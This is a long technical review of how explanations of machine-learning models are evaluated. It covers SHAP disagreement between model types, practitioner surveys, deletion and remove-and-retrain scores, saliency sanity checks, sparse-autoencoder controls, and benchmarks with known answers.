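The comparisons so far applied different explanation methods to the same model. Explanations can also differ between models that make the same prediction, and they should if the models reach it in different ways. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens on 24 public datasets. For each dataset, the study trained four tree-based models and one logistic regression, then compared their SHAP values on the test cases where all five predicted the same label. These were 68.3% of test cases on average.

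In the 20 datasets for which the preprint gives figures on top features, 76.8% of the pairs of explanations differed in at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. The 76.8% includes minor differences, such as the third and fourth features changing places. Two random top-three lists drawn from ten features would differ 99% of the time and have nothing in common 29% of the time, but the datasets had between 4 and 856 features, so no single comparison with chance fits them all. The explanations overlapped, but an applicant given a list of three features would often have received a slightly different list from another model.

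One example uses census data to predict whether someone has a high income. Among 200 people for whom the tree-based model XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana notes that an auditor looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign only in logistic regression's explanation. But the family-relationship field includes the values "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost could have used sex without sex appearing in the list, and the auditor would need to test both models.

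The other example uses ProPublica's data on defendants whom COMPAS had scored. For a defendant whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions (38%) and logistic regression gave the most to age (42%). These are shares of the explanation for one defendant, not shares of defendants, and they describe the two new models rather than COMPAS itself. The full lists are closer than the headline suggests:

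| Position | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior convictions | Age |
| 2 | Age | Prior convictions |
| 3 | Charge degree | Sex |
| 4 | Juvenile felonies | Charge degree |
| 5 | Sex | Race |

Thackshanaramana compares such lists using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two positions. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the study counts anything below 0.5 as substantial disagreement. If the feature missing from each list goes in sixth place, the squared differences add up to 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. The preprint gives 0.30 for this defendant, which doesn't seem to match the weights it prints.

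Across all the comparisons, 35.4% fell below 0.5. Two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. There is a plausible reason for the gap. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

when the features are treated as independent, so the credit for debt never depends on income. A tree-based model can penalise debt more heavily when income is low, and its SHAP values reflect this.

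However, the study may exaggerate the gap. It used one SHAP program for the tree-based models and another for logistic regression, and the two can treat missing features differently. When it used LIME for both kinds of model, on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but using two different SHAP programs could also have widened the gap measured with SHAP.

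To rule out random variation in training, the study retrained XGBoost with different random seeds and got identical rankings. This is weak evidence, because XGBoost makes little or no use of the seed by default, so the experiment may have compared identical models. Neural networks, which do start from random values, disagreed substantially with one another in 34.4% of comparisons. The kind of model therefore can't fully account for the disagreement, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges.

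Even if the exact figures are uncertain, it is sound to conclude that models can make the same prediction for different reasons. This can happen because models that agree on the label for one case may still give that case different scores and label other cases differently. When the bank chooses a model, it also chooses which reasons its applicants receive, even if it thinks it is choosing only for accuracy.

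Thackshanaramana proposes to average the correlations between all pairs of models for each case and to withhold the explanation if the average is low. A low average would show the engineer that the data support several accounts of the case, but not whether the explanation is faithful to the model the bank uses. If that model refused the applicant because of his postcode, that is still the reason even if four other models would have refused him because of his debt.

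### How people choose

Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations of the same model and asked which, if either, they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used what the researchers considered an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Bhatt and colleagues had surveyed the uses of local explanations in 2020. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite that survey among their evidence that explanation tools have had limited impact on developers, experts and decision-makers. They add a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, whom they asked about a recent project that used an explanation method. Respondents could give more than one answer:

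| Question | Answer | Number of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understanding patterns in data | 20 (58.8%) |
| | Increasing trust | 20 (58.8%) |
| | Debugging | 18 (52.9%) |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 (8.8%) |
| Reason for choosing the method | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 (52.9%) |
| | Popular | 16 (47.1%) |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 10 (29.4%) |
| Check on the explanation | Comparison with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
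| | Sanity checks | 13 (38.2%) |
| | Quantitative measures | 12 (35.3%) |
| | User studies | 4 (11.8%) |

Most respondents (24) used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques. Eight respondents said they had not known which method to choose, and nine had been unsure how to set its parameters. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

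People most often check an explanation by comparing it with expert knowledge, which measures how plausible the explanation is. This check could lead an engineer to reject a faithful explanation precisely when the model has a fault. For example, doctors would have rejected the claim that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although it correctly described what one model had learned.

Despite these difficulties, 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them, 15 of them significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among practitioners who misunderstood their tools. The sample is also too small for precise estimates. Even if it were random, the 44.1% who didn't know how to check quality would be compatible with about 29% to 61% of the wider population.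 We also can't learn much about banks from the three people who mentioned regulation, because a bank's compliance department may handle explanations of refusals, and its staff don't usually answer such surveys.

### Whether foundations should come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues think that practitioners struggle because researchers keep producing methods without settling what the methods are for. To support this, they examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined the explanation's objective and only 11% included a user study. Only 18% of the papers were about feature attribution, the practitioners' favourite, while 31% were about concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders.

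The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). That is accurate enough to support the finding that most papers propose new methods, but the small percentages are less reliable. If no paper had a formal definition and the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of them, it would still report about 12%. The true figure could also be higher than 11%, if the model missed some definitions. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

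The paper calls on researchers to put four things ahead of new methods: defining what an explanation is for, specifying the properties it needs, testing it on the task in question, and showing how someone can act on it. For example, an automatic score should count as a measure of quality only after researchers show that it predicts how well people perform a particular task. Moshkovitz and colleagues present counterfactual explanations as a good model because their objective is precise, and "human-understandable concepts" as a bad one because nobody has formally defined a concept.

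They don't ask for a pause in developing methods, and they mostly exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding. This exemption weakens the survey as evidence, because 19% of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability. Some of these presumably aimed at scientific understanding, so they would have had little reason to include a user study.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that foundations can be goals and tests that apply to future methods as well as current ones, and need not be theorems about existing methods. This answers one of the three alternative views they address. Some researchers might say that the existing methods are too flawed to build on, so it would be better to discard them and try new ones. Goals and tests would also help researchers decide what to discard.

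Others might prefer new methods because they bring useful results sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues call this shortsighted and expect clear principles to lead to larger advances in the long run. That is a prediction rather than evidence, and the 26 respondents who found explanations helpful provide some support for preferring new methods. But this support is limited because it rests on respondents' impressions rather than measurements, and only four of the 34 had checked their explanations with a user study.

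An alternative view is that a field's foundations usually come after its working methods. Deep learning worked well before anyone had a good theory of it, and explainability might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could tell whether a new technique was better from the accuracy of its predictions, whereas explainability has no clear signal of progress. This seems right, and it suggests that measurement is more urgent than definitions. Shapley values and counterfactuals both have precise definitions, but these have not settled how to apply either one to a particular model.

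Automatic faithfulness scores seem the easiest way to supply the missing signal for choosing an explanation method, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are now so many scores that people must first decide which one to use.

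## Scoring explanations automatically

A program can score an explanation automatically by running a fixed test on the model and the explanation that outputs a number. These scores are easy to produce because nobody has to know the right explanation or judge whether this one looks sensible. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications that introduce or use such scores and sorted the scores into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which to use.

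### Deletion and insertion curves

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should change the output quickly. To draw a deletion curve, a program replaces the highest-ranked feature with a reference value, then the next, and records the output after each step. A faster fall in the output gives a better score. An insertion curve starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

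For f(a, b) = a · b² at (1, 1), with 0 as the reference value, removing b takes the output from 1 to 0, and removing a as well leaves it at 0. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both rank b first, so their deletion curve is 1, 0, 0. A method that ranked a first would get the same curve. The insertion curve is 0, 0, 1 in both orders, so neither test can distinguish the two rankings. Both tests use only the order of the features, so no choice of reference value could distinguish the gradient's scores of (1, 2) from Integrated Gradients' (1/3, 2/3).

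Other reference values do separate the two rankings, but they don't agree on the winner:

| Reference values for a and b | Output after removing a | Output after removing b | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | b first |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | a first |

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) does not rely on a single reference value. For its monotonicity score, the program varies one feature at a time over its possible values, computes the average error this causes, and checks whether larger errors go with larger attributions. With squared error, if a and b both range evenly from 0 to 1, varying a causes an average error of 1/3 and varying b causes 8/15, so the ranking with b first scores higher. If b ranges only from 0.5 to 1, its error is about 0.22 and the ranking with a first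 scores higher. The result therefore depends on which values the analyst considers possible.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike any the model was trained on, so the output may fall because the input is strange, not because the model has lost information it needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures. A deletion test would therefore have given even a random ranking of the pixels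 a good score.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the score.

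The ROAR experiments tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three image collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition. They also tested a random ranking and an edge filter, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the model.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did worse than the random ranking and no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions, while VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average, did no better than random.

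Squaring a single attribution, without any noisy copies, raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so the methods may originally have failed partly because they ranked pixels that count against the label as unimportant.

Retraining deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but the new network can use features that the old one ignored. ROAR therefore measures what information is left in the data rather than what the original network relied on. If the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), a new model trained without a can learn everything from b, and the score stays the same until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features, which is one reason they remove pixels in several stages.

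Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset to support ROAR, and it shows the same change of question. It has 16 features, but only four carry information about the label. They ranked the other 12 first, which they consider the worst possible order. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR, it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share a source of noise. A least-squares model will generally use the 12 to cancel that noise, just as the model x₁ − x₂ used x₂, so the original model probably did depend on them.

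ROAR can give the worst score to a faithful explanation of a faulty model. Suppose the label always equals x₁, and a badly trained model uses only x₂, which is irrelevant. A faithful explanation ranks x₂ first. When ROAR removes x₂ and trains a new model, that model learns the label from x₁ and gets every case right. A method that always named x₁ without examining the model would get the best possible score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses a similar example to prove that a ROAR score can improve even when an explanation loses all its information about the model.

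They then tested how much this matters on real images by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. It still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and in 74 with another. The figures for ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, were 78 and 76.

The shape of the removed area seems to be the main reason. Two procedures each removed half the pixels from photographs of birds without using the model. A retrained network was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% accurate when they formed a randomly placed rectangle, presumably because a network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels but can't reconstruct a missing head.

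The 81 comparisons are not independent, since they reuse three datasets, and the tally ignores the size of each improvement. Blurring might also help some maps by averaging out noise, which would improve the ranking without adding information. But averaging out noise can't explain the results for the rectangles, so ROAR scores depend at least partly on shape. This casts some doubt on the original study's two winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

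### Stability and sparsity

A stability score measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common version is

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

where E(x) is the explanation at x and the maximum runs over nearby inputs x′. Lower is better. For a · b², raising b from 1 to 1.1 changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (1.21, 2.2), which gives a ratio of about 2.9. A program that printed (1, 2) for every input would get a perfect 0, although its answer would be wrong at (1, 1.1).

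Stable explanations matter to applicants, because two people with nearly identical records would reasonably object if they were given unrelated reasons. But if the model treats them very differently, perhaps because a threshold lies between them, faithful explanations have to differ too.

Sparsity scores favour explanations that concentrate on a few features, since these are easier to read. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for testing explanations of text classifiers, include one based on entropy:

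H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs. The Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) have an entropy of 1, and Integrated Gradients' (1/3, 2/3) has 0.92, which counts as better. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), both methods give (0, 1), with a perfect entropy of 0. The explanation has become "simpler" only because the comparison has changed. The formula doesn't involve the model at all, so an explanation could get the same perfect score by naming one feature at random.

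Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure sparsity relative to the model. Their measure, effective complexity, is the number of top-ranked features that must stay fixed to keep the average error below a chosen limit while all the others vary. A short list of features scores well only if the omitted ones hardly matter. This is a clear improvement for an applicant who receives three reasons out of a hundred, although someone still has to choose the error limit and the range over which the other features vary.

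### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output layer to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

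The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM, and their heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues note that these heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector. An engineer can't use such a method to look for a fault in the weights, because it would produce much the same picture for a network that had learned nothing.

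The results for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. For example, the model w · a · b² has the gradient (w, 2w) at (1, 1). If w changes from 1 to −1, the gradient changes from (1, 2) to (−1, −2), which reverses the signed ranking of the features but leaves their absolute values the same. In the experiments, the signed rankings lost all correlation almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the unsigned heatmaps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph.

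Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no credit when the reference image is black, whatever the network's weights are. The shape of a white digit on a black background therefore always shows in the heatmap. This is partly why someone judging by eye could have mistaken the heatmaps of a network trained on random labels for reasonable explanations.

Passing is weak evidence, because a program that converted the weights into random dots would also pass. Researchers still sometimes treat it as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to a new image model and reports that the heatmaps changed a great deal. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but not that they depend on them in the right way.

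*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method fails the test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop passed on these pictures, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Guided Backprop may therefore depend on the model more than it first appeared to. Still, an engineer who works with ordinary photographs should take the original failure seriously, since Adebayo and colleagues found it on ImageNet.

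### Different scores, different winners

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 scores to 17 attribution methods on ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds. The scores measure faithfulness, robustness (another word for stability) and complexity. They often conflict, so a ranking based on one or two can be unreliable. LATEC therefore ranks methods on all the scores for each criterion and reports how closely the scores agree.

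The researchers also checked that the results for the top five methods held up under other reasonable settings, so the ranking is less likely to be an accident of one setting. But combining scores only cancels errors that differ from score to score. If most of the faithfulness scores work by altering pixels, the unfamiliar inputs this creates may distort all of them in the same direction, and the combined ranking would then be wrong even though it stayed stable across settings.

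Dhaini and colleagues found a similar split for text. They ran eight methods on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. DeepLIFT scored best overall on faithfulness, particularly in tests that weaken words instead of deleting them. Integrated Gradients scored best on simplicity. SHAP scored best on plausibility, which they measured by comparing the words each method identified as important with words that people had marked. They conclude that users should choose a method by the property they need. That is sensible advice, but users must then trust the score for that property, and a bank that cared mainly about satisfying its customers could use the plausibility score to justify a less faithful method.

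Toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI make it easy to compute many scores and report only the flattering ones. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 scores in Quantus. If eight equally good methods were compared on 27 unrelated scores, any given method would have about a 97% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − (7/8)²⁷). Real scores overlap, which lowers the figure, but a developer who reports only the scores her method wins still gives very little evidence that it is better.

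Some researchers use one explanation method to score another. According to an online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, they often treat SHAP as the standard because of its theoretical basis. For a · b², Integrated Gradients gives b two-thirds of the credit and Shapley values give it half, so each method would score lower if the other were the standard. The catalogue also records a warning that the two methods may share biases.

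Local surrogates have a built-in score for how well the simple model fits the complicated one. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez show how this score can mislead. They used LIME to explain a small decision tree that identifies the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from their writing patterns. With the original features, the fit was poor (R² = 0.13, where 1 is perfect), but LIME gave its highest ranks to the features that the tree used. When they overwrote three random features with a meaningless value, the fit rose to 0.39. In the case they examined, one of the overwritten features was essential to the tree's decision, and LIME got the direction of influence wrong for several features.

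### Scores for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't rank input features, so it needs other scores. SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests, has become a common way to compare them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined four kinds of score that researchers have taken as evidence that an SAE has found real features of a language model:

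- Reconstruction measures how much of the variation in the activations the SAE can rebuild.
- Interpretability measures how well a description fits a feature. One language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate the feature and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5.
- Sparse probing measures whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing again gives 0.5.
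- Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, the edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken there.

To find out what can be concluded from a good score, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with parts that stayed random. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activations. One control fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. In a third, the "soft-frozen" control, the decoder's directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

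The soft-frozen control scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The other scores for the same SAE design, on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, were:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

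Korznikov and colleagues say their controls "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different controls, and no single control did equally well on everything. They made 30 comparisons for each score, across two SAE designs and three layers of two language models. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. There were only three training runs per condition, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the controls were equally good.

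However, it adds surprisingly little to some of the scores. On probing, the trained SAE was 0.22 above guessing and the best control was 0.19 above it. On interpretability, the figures were 0.40 and 0.37. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone explains much of the probing result, since among 73,728 features some will track a concept by chance. The controls' use of real activations probably also matters. If a language model represents sentiment strongly, even a random direction may pick up some of it, so the score partly reflects the language model rather than the SAE.

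One objection is that the soft-frozen control is not very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to another direction, including a real feature's, so the control could have learned much of what a trained SAE learns. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a real feature is almost certain to lie outside the permitted range, but this rules out only close matches. A stricter version of the control is more convincing. It required a similarity of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to any new direction, and editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64.

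An interpretability score of 0.90 is therefore poor evidence by itself that an SAE has found the features a language model uses. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three controls alongside every new SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and the controls on each score. Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking for the same reason. A score deserves some trust if it clearly separates real explanations from ones that contain little or no information about the model, but it could still rank two real methods wrongly.

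The controls don't settle whether trained SAEs find real features, because the scores could be too crude to detect a difference. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation, not rejecting SAEs. A separate test gives more direct grounds for doubt, at least about three of the four SAE designs it covered. On artificial activations with known features, those three recovered only 7–9% of the features while rebuilding 71% of the variation.

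The results also do not refute OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, which the researchers selected by steering the model rather than by any of these scores. But steering is a kind of causal edit, and partly random SAEs can support such edits. Repeating the steering experiment with a partly random SAE would show whether finding such a feature required a fully trained one.

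## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Artificial activations made a good test for sparse autoencoders because the researchers had chosen the features. Researchers can test other explanation methods by creating cases where they already know what a correct explanation contains. They can create data in which a known rule turns features into labels, then train a model on it. They can also set every weight in a model by hand, or train a network to behave in a known way, such as relying on a tag in the corner of a picture, and confirm that it does.

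The easiest way to get data with known right answers is to generate it. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (2025), Moustafa generates tables with 48 features and 10,000 rows, splits the rows into groups and labels each group by a different rule. Each row has a record of the features that produced its label, and an explanation scores well if it identifies those features.

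### What determines the label and what the model uses

Suppose the bank's engineer invents 1,000 borrowers and labels them "defaulted" exactly when their debt exceeds 40% of their income. In her data, every defaulted borrower has at least three late payments and no other borrower does. A model that uses only late payments will classify every borrower correctly. She would mark a faithful explanation of this model wrong, because it names late payments and her answer key lists debt, and she would give full marks to a method that named debt without examining the model.

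In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier benchmarks, noting that an imperfectly trained model isn't guaranteed to follow the rule behind its data. In the loan example, even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rule, so the engineer has to test the model itself, for instance by changing only the debt and watching the output.

Even an engineer who knows the model completely has to adopt one method's definition of a feature's share to set numerical attributions as the right answer, since a · b² had four correct ones.

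### Planted bugs and a trial with 54 people

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested which attribution methods reveal which bugs. They planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers, tried up to 15 methods on them, and showed 54 people explanations from three of the methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients).

| Planted bug | What the heatmaps showed | What participants did |
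|---|---|---|
| Every bird on a sky background, every dog on bamboo | Most highlighted the background | Doubted the model but did not clearly reject it |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Almost the same picture with the right label and the wrong one | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Weights randomised from the top layer down | Guided Backprop and several related methods hardly changed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
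| Inputs unlike the training data | Often looked normal, although the ranking of pixels had changed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The background bug is the one in this table that heatmaps succeeded in revealing. The network correctly sorted 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, with no animals, so it had learned to use the background. The team scored each heatmap by its structural similarity to an answer key that marked the whole background. This measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.1.

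A second key weighted the background by the heatmap that the same method produced for the background alone. With this key, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad came first with 0.98. VarGrad was therefore best or second worst for the same network and bug, depending on the key. The second key uses the tested method's own output, so a high score partly shows that the method is consistent with itself.

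In the trial, participants played quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model; 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background bug; and 1, 2 and 1 for the model with flipped labels. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the model with the background bug highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it.

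Every participant saw heatmaps, so the trial can't show how people would have done without them. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise a wrong breed themselves. Someone checking X-rays without medical training could not recognise a wrong prediction that way.

### Spurious correlations that the user does not suspect

The same group's next study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), dealt with the case where explanations should be most valuable, when a model has a fault that nobody has thought of. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

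They also checked what each network had learned. They took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the network switched to the class associated with that signal. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal. This check mostly establishes whether a network uses the signal in its data, although a network that responds to the signal may use other features as well.

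When the tag was in the picture, the four attribution methods produced heatmaps of the faulty hand X-ray network that resembled a key showing only the tag (similarity 0.65 to 0.81). But the normal network's heatmaps also resembled this key (0.46 to 0.61), although that network ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether a network relies on it, for example by covering the tag, but does not establish that it does. TCAV, which tests for a concept the user supplies, detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms. It could not reliably detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it.

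To test the case where nobody suspects the signal, the team compared heatmaps from the faulty and normal networks on pictures without it. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to the signal. Their results support this less clearly, because the heatmaps did differ: three of the four methods had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which the paper mostly counts as weak. But an engineer with a single faulty network has no normal one to compare it with, and she could not tell from a difference that she should look for a tag.

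Another, simpler reason for the failure is that even a perfectly faithful heatmap cannot highlight a tag in a picture that has none. Nobody suspected the source tags in the PASCAL horse pictures either, but heatmaps could reveal them because some of the pictures contained one. Inspecting the right inputs may matter as much as suspecting the fault.

The study included a second trial, with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious signals and not others. The median recommendations, again from 1 to 5, were:

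| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV led informed ones to do so. Still, SmoothGrad and TCAV helped uninformed participants somewhat, lowering their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 while leaving their rating of the normal model at 4. Influential training images lowered both ratings, which suggests that participants became more distrustful in general rather than detecting the fault. A rating of 3 might make a careful engineer investigate further, but it wouldn't stop a company from selling the model.

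*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations after all. It also compares explanations of models with and without the fault. If the explanations differ, they contain some information about the fault, but an engineer with only the faulty model still has to recognise it. Both papers may therefore be right, because *EDS* concerns the information in an explanation and the earlier paper concerns what people do with it.

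### Unit tests on hand-built networks

Software engineers use unit tests to check one small behaviour at a time. In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues do the same for attribution methods, pairing artificial data with small networks whose weights they set by hand. In one network, a feature can cancel another, as a recent dose of a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, zero is a meaningful value, as it is for a heart rate. The errors below are average squared differences from the answer key, so 0 is perfect:

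| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
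| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

All six methods explain a weighted sum correctly, but none of them does best on every other test. Some of the failures have obvious causes. Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, so a feature with a value of zero never gets credit. In the cancellation network, the cancelling features push the internal slopes to zero, so methods that use gradients can't detect either feature.

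The poor results for Kernel SHAP are more puzzling. They seem more likely to come from too few samples than from its linear surrogate, which Lee and colleagues suggest is the cause. With enough samples, Kernel SHAP returns exact Shapley values for any model, and Shapley sampling estimates the same values with much smaller errors. If too few samples were used, the test measured the effect of a program setting rather than the method itself.

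Shapley sampling's small errors may come partly from the answer key. Integrated Gradients matches the key exactly for interactions and AND. A key that matches one of these methods may lower the other's score even where both are right.

The tests are also good at catching faulty software. One network ignores some of its features, but the version of DeepLIFT in the widely used Captum library gave those features so much credit that its error was 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and then normalising the result. Following this advice reduced the error to 0. A bank that used the default version could have told applicants they were refused because of factors that played no part in the decision.

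The results changed when the team trained networks on the same data instead of building them. On cancellation, Integrated Gradients' error fell from 0.175 to 0.060, while Shapley sampling's rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so Shapley sampling no longer had the lower error. Trained networks may spread the cancellation over many neurons, which would leave some slopes above zero. But the trained networks also made prediction errors, so the answer key may no longer describe them correctly.

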